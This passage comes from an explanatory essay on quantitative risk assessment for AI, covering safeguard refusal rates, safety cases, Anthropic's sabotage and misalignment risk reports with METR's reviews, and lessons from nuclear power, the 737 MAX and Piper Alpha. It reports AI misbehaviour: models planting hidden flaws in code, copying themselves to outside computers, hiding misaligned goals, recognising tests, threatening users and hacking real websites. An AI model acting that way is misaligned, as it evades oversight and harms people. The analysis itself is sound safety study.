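The assessor also has to check whether the 80% refers to single requests or whole attacks. If the safeguard refuses 80% of requests and every criminal makes two independent requests, only 64% of the criminals (0.8²) are refused both times. The model then helps in 360 attacks instead of 200, the added damage is $14.4 million, and the system fails. Red-teaming contests usually report success per attempt, so an assessor cannot use their results directly in a calculation about whole attacks.

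### Adding a safety margin

The added damage in the example comes from one short formula:

attacks × share that get help × increase in success rate × cost per success

1,000 × 20% × 2 percentage points × $2 million = $8 million

The system only just passes. It would reach the $10 million limit if the assisted success rate were 3.5% instead of 3%, if the safeguard denied help in 75% of attacks instead of 80%, or if the model led criminals to attack about 7% more often. Few experts would claim to know any of these numbers that precisely.

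A safety margin allows for such errors. The assessor can add one by replacing the best guess with a pessimistic one. If the assessor assumes an assisted success rate of 5%, the added damage becomes $16 million and the system fails. The developer could then improve the safeguard until it denied help in 90% of attacks, which would bring the added damage back to $8 million (1,000 × 10% × 4 percentage points × $2 million). The system would pass again, and this time the estimate would allow for a stronger model than the evaluators found.

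The margin should also cover improvements after release. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of expected gains from better prompts and scaffolding, as well as gains from further training. If the model improves by more than this, the developer has to submit a new assessment. Campos and colleagues say evaluators should aim for an upper estimate of a model's abilities and put at least as much effort into elicitation as an attacker would.

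The assessor has to choose the margin by judging how wrong the evaluators might be, because a model's failure on a test does not put a firm upper limit on its ability. But a large margin can be too strict. If the assessor assumed a 10% success rate as a precaution, the developer would need a safeguard that denied help in more than 94% of attacks, and might have to hold back a model that would have done little harm.

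### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold applies to only one of the numbers in this calculation. Suppose one regulator forbids any model that raises the attackers' success rate above 5%, while another forbids any system that adds more than $10 million of damage a year. They would reach different decisions about two of these four systems:

| System | Success rate with help | Attacks where help is denied | Added damage | 5% capability threshold | $10 million risk threshold |
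|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 80% | $8 million | Pass | Pass |
| B | 3% | 0% | $40 million | Pass | Fail |
| C | 10% | 95% | $9 million | Fail | Pass |
| D | 10% | 80% | $36 million | Fail | Fail |

System B uses a fairly weak model, but nothing stops criminals from using it, perhaps because the developer published its parameters. System C uses a much stronger model behind a very good safeguard. The capability threshold allows B and forbids C, although B would do more than four times as much damage as C.

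Most companies' capability thresholds trigger extra safeguards instead of a ban, which would help system C. But the company still has to decide how good the safeguards must be. Campos and colleagues derive two thresholds from a limit on risk, one for ability and one for safeguards, so that each level of ability has a minimum level of protection. With the $10 million limit, a model that gives attackers a 3% success rate needs a safeguard that denies help in at least 75% of attacks. That minimum rises to 87.5% at a 5% success rate and to about 94.4% at 10%.

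Campos and colleagues give a hypothetical example. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, the developer must protect it from theft to a specified security standard, to keep the annual chance of it causing $500 million in economic damage below 1%. If the developer cannot meet the standard, development stops until it can. Pairing a test score with a required safeguard lets staff check two measurable numbers during training without redoing the whole assessment, but the pair is valid only as long as the risk model behind it is.

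The illustration also states the limit as the chance of a very large loss. A 1% annual chance of losing $500 million averages $5 million a year, so it would pass a $10 million limit on average damage. Many governments would still consider this risk worse than two or three ordinary attacks. A regulator concerned about catastrophes therefore needs to limit the chance of extreme harm as well as the average harm. Touzet and colleagues go further and want firm guarantees against the very worst events, as other industries have, but acknowledge that developers cannot yet provide these for current AI models.

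Like Khlaaf and Myers West, Campos and colleagues want a democratic process to set the limit on acceptable risk. Until one does, developers should publish their own limits. A developer that chooses its safeguards without stating a limit has still accepted some level of risk, but outsiders cannot tell how much.

### Presenting the assessment as a safety case

A developer that wants approval has to set out its reasoning so that someone else can check it. Many industries use a safety case for this, and AI developers have begun to adopt the format. It consists of a claim that the system is safe enough in a particular setting, an argument for the claim, and evidence for each part of the argument. For the system with the improved safeguard, it might look like this:

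| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Releasing the system as a monitored online service will add less than $10 million a year in damage from these attacks |
| Argument | With the model's help, at most 5% of attacks succeed. The safeguard denies help in at least 90% of attacks. The number of attacks and the cost of each success will not rise much. |
| Evidence | Evaluation results and the experts' reasoning, the red-teamers' report, crime statistics |

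A good reviewer would probably start with the number of attacks, because crime statistics from before the release cannot show whether the model will attract new criminals. If attacks became 10% more frequent, the expected damage would be $30.8 million and the claim would be false.

Buhl and colleagues explain that a safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe unless the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe. This reverses the usual rule that a model may be deployed if the tests find nothing. The developer has to explain why following its own safety policy keeps the risk acceptable, as well as list the tests it completed and prove that it followed the policy. An independent reviewer then examines the case, and the company's board or a regulator makes the decision.

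The sketch by Buhl and colleagues shows how demanding the claim can be. It defines an unacceptable risk as at least a one in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. By the rule of three, showing directly that the risk is below that level would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event. A developer would instead have to calculate the risk from larger probabilities, as in a fault tree. Seven barriers that each fail one time in ten would give one in 10 million, but only if they fail independently. If a single trick could get past several of them, the real risk would be much higher.

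Buhl and colleagues do not suggest their sketch would be good enough for a real system. The sketch relies on the model being unable to cause a catastrophe, which is plausible only for fairly weak models. For more capable models, the developer would have to argue that the safeguards work or that the model will not use its abilities to cause harm.

Wisakanto and colleagues object that a developer may define a safety case's setting more narrowly than the one in which people will use the system, which leaves inconvenient risks out of the argument. They also object that the argument can depend on every claim in it, so that one false claim invalidates the whole case. Touzet and colleagues add that a safety case does not aim to cover every scenario or estimate how likely each one is. They want developers to build the risk model first and use its results as evidence in the safety case. That order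 makes it harder to leave out an inconvenient hazard, because a reviewer can compare the safety case with the full list of scenarios.

### Including the organisation and the setting

Critics of regulation that focuses on models argue that a risk assessment must also cover the people, organisations and institutions around a model. Harm often comes from how these interact, so making each technical part less hazardous may not make anyone safer. After the New Orleans levees failed during Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the authorities built a $14.5 billion flood-control system. But weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths, so an assessment of the levees alone would have missed much of the danger.

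A chatbot developer may test whether a filter blocks harmful answers to single questions, while some users hold very long conversations that make the model's safety training less effective. Banning such use in the terms of service does not remove the risk. Car manufacturers have to allow for "ordinary abuse" of their vehicles even if the contract forbids it, and critics want AI assessors to allow for misuse in the same way.

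A risk assessment can use system-theoretic process analysis, an engineering method in which the assessor draws the system as a set of controllers, some of them human, and examines what happens if one acts wrongly or too late. Touzet and colleagues describe a company with an automated checker and a team that monitors the model after release. A malicious user disguises a request for a laboratory protocol, and the checker approves it. The staff could overrule the checker, but they respond too late. The checker might be accurate in most tests and the staff might be competent, so testing each separately could miss the problem.

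In the worked example, the 80% might depend on staff responding quickly to warnings about suspicious users. If the company cut that team in half, the safeguard might stop fewer attacks and the added damage could exceed the limit, even though the model's evaluation scores would stay the same. An assessor therefore needs to know how many people do this work, what authority they have and how quickly they act.

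The developer cannot know the setting of every customer. A hospital understands much better than the developer how its nurses will use an AI tool and what happens when the tool fails. The critics therefore want organisations that deploy AI to assess their own uses with help from outside experts, starting with a map of the people and equipment involved. This makes sense for hospitals, banks and government agencies. But criminals will not assess their own use of a model, so the developer still needs to assess the risk of misuse before release.

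## Where risk assessments of AI are unreliable

The $8 million of added damage in the worked example came from multiplying four numbers, two of which could be taken from crime statistics. Nobody has such statistics for a catastrophe caused by AI, so the assessor has to rely much more on judgement. Critics of risk assessment object that the result is a guess presented as a measurement.

### Harms with no history

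An insurer can estimate next year's car accidents because millions of people drove last year. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who consider it meaningless to estimate the probability of a disaster from human-level AI because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions".

A short record without failures is hardly better evidence of safety than no record. The space shuttle Challenger made nine successful flights before it broke apart in 1986, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* counts those successes among the reasons engineers neglected safety warnings. Nine launches without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28% per launch, using the 95% confidence bound that the rule of three approximates.

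A few months without a catastrophe after an AI model's release is weak evidence about how likely the model is to cause one. Suppose one assessor thinks the chance is 10% per year, and another thinks it is 0.1%. The first estimate implies a 97.4% chance of three months without a catastrophe, and the second implies a 99.97% chance. Someone who initially considered the two estimates equally likely to be right would, after three such months, give the first about a 49% chance and the second about 51%.

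Assessors usually reply that they can break a rare event into steps and find data for some of them. This works fairly well for ransomware, because criminals have carried out every step many times, but less well for a model that secretly undermines its developer's safety research. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic multiplies the probability of such misbehaviour by the expected harm and by the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls this an accounting identity, which is true by definition but useful only if someone can measure the parts. Anthropic mostly describes the parts in words such as "low" and "very unlikely".

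### How far experts disagree

Without data, assessors ask experts. In early 2026 Anthropic asked 16 of its staff whether Claude Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* and its later review of Anthropic's work on automated research together give the first answers:

| Answer | Staff |
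|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months (less than a 50% chance) | 11 |
| Likely within three months | 3 |
| Already possible | 2 |

These people all worked for the company that built the model, and they were asked about only the next three months. Forecasting how strangers will use a model over several years is presumably harder.

Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the more worrying answers. It concluded that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or, on reflection, become more pessimistic about the model's capabilities, and reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, one of the five never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in Anthropic's summaries of these conversations, but people may find it harder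 to give an alarming answer in a conversation than in a survey.

Part of the disagreement therefore came from a badly defined question, which better wording could fix. Discussion between experts, as in the study by Murray and colleagues, also helps. But experts can converge on a wrong answer, and METR's earlier research made it sceptical that people can judge how AI affects even their own work. An assessor who reports only the final consensus leaves out useful information. In the Anthropic survey, 5 of 16 people first gave a worrying answer, which is arguably more informative than the final count of zero.

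### False precision

Many organisations present their risks in a matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other. Each cell has a rating, such as "medium" or "high". The bands can put two risks in the wrong order. Suppose a matrix has one likelihood band for 1–10% a year and another for 10–100%, and a severity band for damage between $10 million and $100 million:

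| Risk | Chance per year | Damage | Rating | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of customer data | 9% | $90 million | Medium | $8.1 million |
| Payment fraud | 11% | $11 million | High | $1.2 million |

The matrix ranks fraud above data theft, although data theft has nearly seven times the expected damage. Even two risks in the same cell can differ a hundredfold in expected damage, since a 1% chance of $10 million in damage comes to $100,000 and a 10% chance of $100 million comes to $10 million.

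A single dollar figure avoids the bands but can be just as misleading. The $8 million in the worked example is the product of four numbers. Suppose each has a 90% chance of being within a factor of three of the truth, and is as likely to be too high as too low. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product has a 90% chance of being within a factor of nine (3^√4 = 9) of the truth. That range runs from about $0.9 million to $72 million, so the true figure could be well below or well above the regulator's $10 million limit.

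If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the damage has about a 43% chance of exceeding the limit. The expected damage, which is the average over all the possibilities, is nearly $20 million, because the true damage could be tens of millions of dollars above the best guess but at most $8 million below it. So a system can pass on its best guess even though its expected damage is almost twice the limit.

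The usual remedy is to report the whole range, which is more honest but leaves the regulator to decide whether a 43% chance of exceeding the limit is acceptable. Conservative assumptions make that decision easier but can greatly exaggerate the risk. An assessor who takes the pessimistic end of all four ranges multiplies $8 million by 81 and gets $648 million, nine times the top of the range for the product. A better method is to calculate the range for the product first and then choose a cautious point within it.

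### Hazards that nobody listed

An assessor adds up the risk from each scenario on a list, so a scenario missing from the list counts as zero. Anthropic's assessments of misaligned models (models that act against their developer's intentions) use a list of pathways to catastrophe, such as a model planting hidden flaws in code to help future models or copying itself to outside computers. The 2025 pilot assessment had nine pathways, and the 2026 assessments had eight.

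Anthropic argues that its list of eight pathways is sufficient, but thezvi disagrees. A developer prepares its defences for the listed pathways, so evidence that the defences work against those eight is weak evidence that they would work against a ninth. In February 2026 Anthropic's description of the threat included "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations". But according to thezvi, the August report excludes honest mistakes and concentrates on intentional harm, although much of the damage in OpenAI's July incident was incidental. The report also has no separate threat model for cyberattacks, even though Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its rating for misalignment.

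An assessor can allow for missing hazards by raising the overall risk estimate. Anthropic did something like this in August, when it chose a rating of "low" because it had become less certain, though it argued that its individual claims still supported "very low". This is sensible, but nobody has a good method for deciding how large the allowance should be. Outside reviewers can also find gaps. METR pointed out that part of Anthropic's February argument would be much weaker if another major AI developer used Claude on a large scale. Anthropic had stated this condition in its 2025 assessment but then left it out.

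### Adding unlike harms

A regulator who wants one total for a system has to put different harms on the same scale. Suppose a bank is choosing between two AI systems. System A would lead to $30 million a year in losses from cyberattacks and would wrongly refuse loans to 1,000 people because of their ethnicity. System B would lead to $10 million in losses and 5,000 wrongful refusals. If each refusal counts as w dollars of harm, the two systems are equally harmful when:

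30,000,000 + 1,000w = 10,000,000 + 5,000w

w = $5,000

B looks safer if w is below $5,000 per refusal, and A looks safer if it is above that. Better tests or crime data would not settle which is safer, because the disagreement is about how much discrimination matters. An assessor who leaves discrimination out because it is hard to price has in effect set w to zero.

A regulator can avoid adding different harms together by setting a separate limit for each kind. This makes the judgement public, because someone has to state how many wrongful refusals are too many. The trade-off remains, however. If A exceeds one limit and B exceeds the other, the regulator must either refuse both or decide which limit to relax.

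In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), the law professor Margot Kaminski argues that a legislature that treats AI harms as risks takes on the "policy baggage" of risk regulation, meaning the assumptions and problems that risk regulation brings from other fields. Risk regulation works best on harms that people can count, so it tends to overlook other harms and the people they affect, who are often already marginalised. It can also present a policy decision as a technical one.

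Risk regulation also rests on the assumption that people will use the technology, so the regulator's job is to fix it. Regulators less often consider whether anyone should use it for a certain purpose at all. Risk regulation usually does nothing to compensate people who have been harmed, but victims can recover money in a lawsuit, and that cost gives the company a reason to be more careful.

Kaminski distinguishes at least four kinds of risk regulation and does not claim that these problems are the same in each. American agencies developed a heavily quantitative kind between the 1960s and the 1980s. American environmental law uses assessments mainly for democratic oversight. Britain has used risk to decide where regulators should concentrate their efforts. Under the voluntary standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, companies manage risk internally. The preference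 for countable harms is presumably strongest in the quantitative kind, while companies have the most freedom under the voluntary standards.

A law can also address some of the criticism. A regulator with the power to refuse release need not assume that every system will be used, and a legislature can require assessments while preserving the right to sue. The bias towards countable harms is harder to correct, because a written argument about dignity or fairness tends to carry less weight than a dollar figure, even when the rules allow both.

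### What reviewers found in Anthropic's assessments

Anthropic has published several assessments of its own models and let METR review some of them with access to confidential material. The first two concern sabotage, in which a model acting on its own contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, covered the models that Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025, and a second report covered Claude Opus 4.6. The third assessment, part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February, covers the danger that models could automate research. METR reached these conclusions:

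| Assessment | Anthropic's rating | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, October 2025 | Very low, not fully negligible | Agreed |
| Sabotage, February 2026 | Very low but not negligible | Agreed, with two major objections |
| Automated research, February 2026 | Very low | Agreed, but found the evidence inadequate |

In the first review, METR found the evidence clearly presented but doubted whether Claude Opus 4 would need to write down its reasoning to pursue a misaligned goal. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists 3 significant and 9 minor issues. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, many of which Anthropic addressed by revising its report.

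In the second, METR fully agreed that five of the eight pathways contributed little risk, and mostly agreed about the other three. Its two major objections were that Anthropic had relied on artificial test scenarios without examining in depth whether the model recognised them, and that Anthropic had very little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. METR was also unsure about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals. Anthropic's revision removed two significant and six minor issues but did not change METR's overall conclusion.

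The third review was the most critical. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on the survey of 16 staff. The lowest available answer was "<50%", so all 16 could have put the chance at 40% and the result would have looked just as reassuring. METR recommends adding an option below 1%. It also objects that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it, for example by running every experiment while people choose the direction.

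METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It agreed because of its own evaluations and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a scientific field. The lack of such reports is better evidence than the absence of a catastrophe, since many people would try to use such an ability and some would report it. But that evidence was not available when Anthropic first released the model, which is when a regulator would have had to decide.

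In all three cases, the review improved the text but did not change the rating. The more likely explanation is that the risk really was very low and Anthropic had argued this badly, rather than that METR was too lenient. Anthropic could veto publication, a right METR wants to end, but METR published severe criticism, and the only redaction in the two 2026 reviews was a minor rewording.

Incidents have changed the ratings more than reviews have. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Four months later, the rating rose to "low". Anthropic had also discovered that its filters against biological weapons had not covered its contractors' conversations. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this gap lasted eleven months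 and ended in April. Anthropic's February assessment had therefore relied on a safeguard that was partly switched off. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that the company then retroactively worsened an earlier rating for chemical and biological weapons.

A regulator could not have enforced Anthropic's risk ratings. thezvi notes that "low" and "very low" have no strict definition, and would be inclined to rate the overall misalignment risk "medium". In June Anthropic corrected the summary of a safety document, which had said "low" where the main text said "very low". With a numerical limit, readers could at least have asked whether the difference mattered. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the correction, and updating assessments after incidents is a real strength.

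A fair defence of such verbal assessments is that a number would be largely invented. METR's detailed objections also show that outsiders can test a written argument claim by claim. Even so, a developer could give each word a broad numerical range and say in advance which findings would change its rating.

### Waiting for evidence of risk

One response to such uncertain risk estimates is to wait for better evidence before regulating. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, gave a similar reason when he vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, writing that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science".

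*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* objects that companies control much of the evidence. After Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. The paper also compares recent calls for more evidence with similar calls about tobacco in 1965 and climate change in 1990 that helped delay regulation. The comparison shows that calls for more evidence can be abused, but not that they are wrong about AI, because it includes only warnings that came true.

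More usefully, the paper distinguishes two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do, like a ban on a food ingredient, while process rules govern how they do it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. A duty to keep records and report incidents is far less burdensome than a ban if the feared harm turns out to be unlikely, and it produces the evidence needed to decide later whether to impose a ban.

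Thezvi reports that after OpenAI's July incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past runs and found three previously unnoticed incidents in which its models had hacked real websites. The office of US Rep. Casar asks in a letter whether Anthropic can now affirm that there were no others. The evidence was already in Anthropic's files, and a legal duty to look for it might have brought it out sooner. It is therefore unreasonable to demand proof of danger before adopting rules on records and reporting. Demanding proof is more reasonable before a permanent ban, where a mistake would do much more harm.

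### Which weaknesses evaluations share

Some of these problems would remain if a regulator relied on test scores alone. Evaluators can't write tests for hazards that nobody has thought of, and they favour what they can measure. For example, developers can fairly easily train a model not to insult an ethnic group, and a test can confirm it, but *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* cites studies in which such models still showed subtler biases. Evaluation awareness also weakens any risk assessment that uses test scores, as METR's objection to the sabotage report illustrates.

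The problems with estimating likelihood and adding up different kinds of harm come from risk assessment itself. An evaluator can measure whether a model breaks into a network without predicting how many criminals will use it or comparing the harm of stolen money with that of a wrongly refused loan. The test result doesn't depend on how a regulator later answers those questions.

Risk estimates are also much harder to disprove than claims that a model cannot do something, which a single success refutes. If a developer says that the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% a year, a year without one is almost no evidence for or against the estimate. A catastrophe would be strong evidence against it, but would come too late to be useful for preventing that harm. Until then, outsiders can challenge only the estimate's reasoning and inputs, which requires the kind of access that Anthropic voluntarily gave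 METR.

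## Approval by risk assessment in nuclear power, aviation and offshore oil

For decades, regulators in nuclear power, aviation and offshore oil have approved dangerous equipment using risk estimates that they could not check against a long record of disasters. In all three industries, the company seeking approval writes the risk assessment, and a public authority can reject it. The regulators differ in how they use risk thresholds and what evidence they require.

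| | Nuclear power (US) | Airliners (US and Europe) | Offshore oil and gas (Britain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold | The nuclear regulator, as a goal and not a licensing limit | The aviation regulators, for each dangerous kind of failure | The law, which requires risk "as low as reasonably practicable", and the safety regulator, which adds upper limits |
| Who writes the assessment | The company applying for a licence | The manufacturer | The operator |
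| Who may refuse | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The Federal Aviation Administration or its European counterpart | The Health and Safety Executive |
| Main evidence | Design analysis, accident probabilities, several layers of protection | Failure data for parts, fault analysis, flight tests, checks on how engineers wrote the software | Studies of fires and explosions, evacuation plans, the operator's management system |

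### Nuclear power

Chauncey Starr, the engineer who wanted democratic institutions to decide which risks to accept, tried to infer an acceptable level of risk from the risks people already took. In 1969 he compared the death rates and benefits of activities such as driving, flying and mining. He suggested that people accept risks they choose that are about 1,000 times as great as those imposed on them, and that the acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit.

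Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted curves to Starr's data and found that risk rose with roughly the square of the benefit for chosen risks and the sixth power for imposed ones. Starr's curve for imposed risks was based on only four data points. He had valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, but another reasonable method gives about $100. Otway and Cohen concluded that the results depended too heavily on such assumptions.

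Starr's later proposal, *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (1981), did not use the formula. It suggested an upper bound of one death per 10,000 people a year, similar to the risks of everyday life, and a design target of one in 100 million. (The abstract converts the design target to 0.1 deaths per million people, but the correct figure is 0.01.) The gap is a safety margin, so a plant designed to meet the target would still be within the upper bound if the designer's risk estimate was 1,000 times too low.

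Regulators of the first American reactors in the 1950s had too little experience to estimate how likely accidents were, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. They assumed that a severe accident would happen, calculated an upper limit on its consequences, and relied on containment and distance from the public. The first full study of accident probabilities came out in 1975.

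In 1979, shortly after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the NRC's advisory committee recommended numerical safety goals. The NRC adopted two in 1986:

- For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents.
- For people living within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes of cancer.

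If about 1 in 2,000 people die in accidents each year and 1 in 500 die of cancer, the limits are 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000. Both limit the risk to an individual, so they do not become stricter when more people live nearby. The advisory committee had wanted to give large accidents extra weight by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so that an accident that killed 1,000 people would count as much as about 4,000 separate deaths. The goals also set no limit on contaminated land. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, the NRC considered broader changes to how it treats economic damage, but only updated its cost-benefit guidance.

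To estimate the risk from a plant, engineers use probabilistic risk assessment, which combines fault trees and event trees for all the accidents they can identify. Lochbaum (2016), in *PRA Nuclear Power Safety*, gives a small example with deliberately inflated numbers. A reactor loses its normal supply of cooling water, and five other systems might replace it. The core is damaged only if all five fail:

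0.95 × 0.26 × 0.12 × 0.32 × 0.28 ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%

If the third system is out for repair, its chance of failure rises from 12% to 100%, and the chance of core damage rises to about 2.2%. If the second system fails 35% of the time instead of 26%, the chance of core damage rises only to about 0.36%. Inspectors can therefore see which equipment deserves most of their attention, even if they doubt the exact figures. To get a yearly frequency of core damage, an engineer multiplies the chance of core damage by how often the normal supply fails each year, then adds the results for other kinds of accident.

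Multiplying the failure probabilities of separate safety systems is misleading if one event can disable several of them. At Fukushima, a tsunami cut off the power that much of the safety equipment needed. According to *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), critics afterwards complained that the assessments had not predicted this scenario and had made major accidents look much rarer than the world's accident record did. An NRC commissioner thought that the comparison with the accident record was oversimplified and that the complaint about prediction rested on a misunderstanding of what such models are for.

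Risk estimates for similar plants can also differ widely. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, describes two Tennessee plants with the same design and the same owner. An accident at one was originally estimated to be about 13 times as likely as at the other. Some recalculation reduced the difference to a factor of two.

The NRC avoids relying too much on these numbers. In 1990 it called a core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year a useful benchmark, but said the uncertainties were too large to make such figures a licensing requirement. Its legal test is "adequate protection" of the public, which Congress left undefined. A plant that complies with the NRC's rules normally meets this test, and the safety goals help the NRC judge whether the rules are strict enough.

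A new licensing route, open since April 2026, gives risk assessment a larger role. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains that applicants who choose it analyse the hazards of their own design instead of following a fixed list of design criteria. They may propose their own risk measures and targets, but can use them only if the NRC accepts them. When a member of the public asked for a number for acceptable risk, the NRC (2026) declined to give one. It said in reply to another comment that no single requirement decides whether a plant is "safe enough". Applicants must also show several layers of protection, because a low calculated risk might be wrong.

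### The one-in-a-billion rule for airliners

American and European rules require that any failure that would prevent an airliner from flying and landing safely be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. The number came from accident records. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so all such faults together could cause one accident per 10 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally:

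10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

A manufacturer could not demonstrate with flight tests that a failure occurs less than once per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, it would need 3 billion hours without the failure, which would take 100 aircraft more than 3,400 years of continuous flying. A test programme lasts a few thousand hours. Its main purpose is to check how the aircraft handles and whether the assumptions in the analysis are correct.

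Manufacturers instead estimate how often each part fails and use redundancy to make a combined failure rare. Suppose a control system has two independent channels, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours. The chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion, which is within the limit. But if one failure in every 100 disabled both channels, they would fail together once in 10 million hours, 100 times too often. Manufacturers must therefore also look for common causes, such as a fire that burns through both sets of wiring. Under the rules, no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely.

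Regulators require stricter development and checking of software as the consequences of an error become more serious. They do not ask for a failure rate, because software does not wear out and every copy contains the same mistakes. For the most critical software, engineers must trace every part of the code to a written requirement, which nobody can do with the parameters of a neural network.

### How the Boeing 737 MAX passed

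Two almost new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a wrong reading from one sensor activated MCAS, software that pushed the nose down when the aircraft seemed to be pointing too steeply upwards. The pilots tried to pull the nose up, and MCAS repeatedly pushed it down again.

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake, and rated the effect in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". The rules allow a major failure up to once in 100,000 flight hours, or 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one. Indonesia's accident investigators found that a worse rating would have required Boeing to do a more rigorous fault analysis. MCAS used only one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

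The rating depended on the assumption that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. According to the US House committee that investigated the crashes, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had found the result catastrophic. Boeing later let MCAS move the tail about four times as far each time it activated. The National Transportation Safety Board pointed out in 2019 that Boeing had also never tested how pilots would cope with the several alarms a faulty sensor could set off at once.

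The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could have challenged the rating, but Boeing's staff were doing much of the agency's work. American law allows the FAA to delegate certification tasks to a manufacturer's employees, because the agency does not have enough specialists of its own. By late 2016 it had delegated most of the certification plans for the MAX, including the safety assessment that covered MCAS. The FAA's engineers did not fully understand how much MCAS had changed. Boeing, whose employees did the checking, was trying to avoid expensive simulator training for its customers' pilots.

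The second MAX crash happened even though the FAA had already estimated the risk. After the first crash, the FAA calculated that the MAX could have about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix it. The FAA warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came about three months after the estimate.

The crashes were strong evidence against Boeing's analysis. The fleet of just under 400 aircraft had been in service for 22 months, so it could not have flown more than about 6.4 million hours. If the failure had met the one-in-a-billion limit, the chance of even one such crash would have been below 1%. In 2020 Congress tightened the FAA's control over the employees who act on its behalf, and regulators let the MAX return only after Boeing had made MCAS compare both sensors.

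### Piper Alpha and the safety case

On 6 July 1988 gas exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the British part of the North Sea, and 167 people died. Maintenance workers had removed a safety valve from a pump and sealed the opening with a loosely fitted cover. The night shift did not know the valve was missing and started the pump. The fire grew much worse when it burst the gas pipelines from neighbouring platforms. Occidental, the operator, had received warnings that these pipelines could feed a large fire, but had considered such a fire too unlikely to require major changes.

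Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, made 106 recommendations in 1990. Until then the Department of Energy had both promoted oil production and enforced safety, mostly through detailed rules about equipment. A government inspector had visited Piper Alpha shortly before the disaster without discovering how badly its operator managed maintenance permits. Cullen thought that an operator could comply with the equipment rules without examining how its platform as a whole might fail. He recommended that each operator write a safety case, and that enforcement move to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which had no responsibility for production.

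Regulations adopted in 1992 made it illegal to operate a platform without a safety case that the HSE had accepted. The operator has to identify every hazard that could cause a major accident, evaluate the risks and explain how it controls them. It also has to show that workers could shelter from a fire long enough to escape. It must review the safety case at least every five years and revise it when the platform changes significantly.

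The HSE treats a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year as about the most that any worker should face. Below that level, the operator must still take any further precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The operator therefore can't stop as soon as it gets just below the limit, but it and the HSE are left to argue about what "grossly" means. When the HSE accepts a safety case, it agrees that the operator's approach to risk is sound but does not certify that the platform is safe.

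### A safety case that nobody used

A safety case can also be a formality. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence only a few years earlier to find such dangers.

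The Nimrod Review, an independent inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, reported in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors. The people who prepared it assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for about 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork to confirm this. BAE Systems left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that it had finished.

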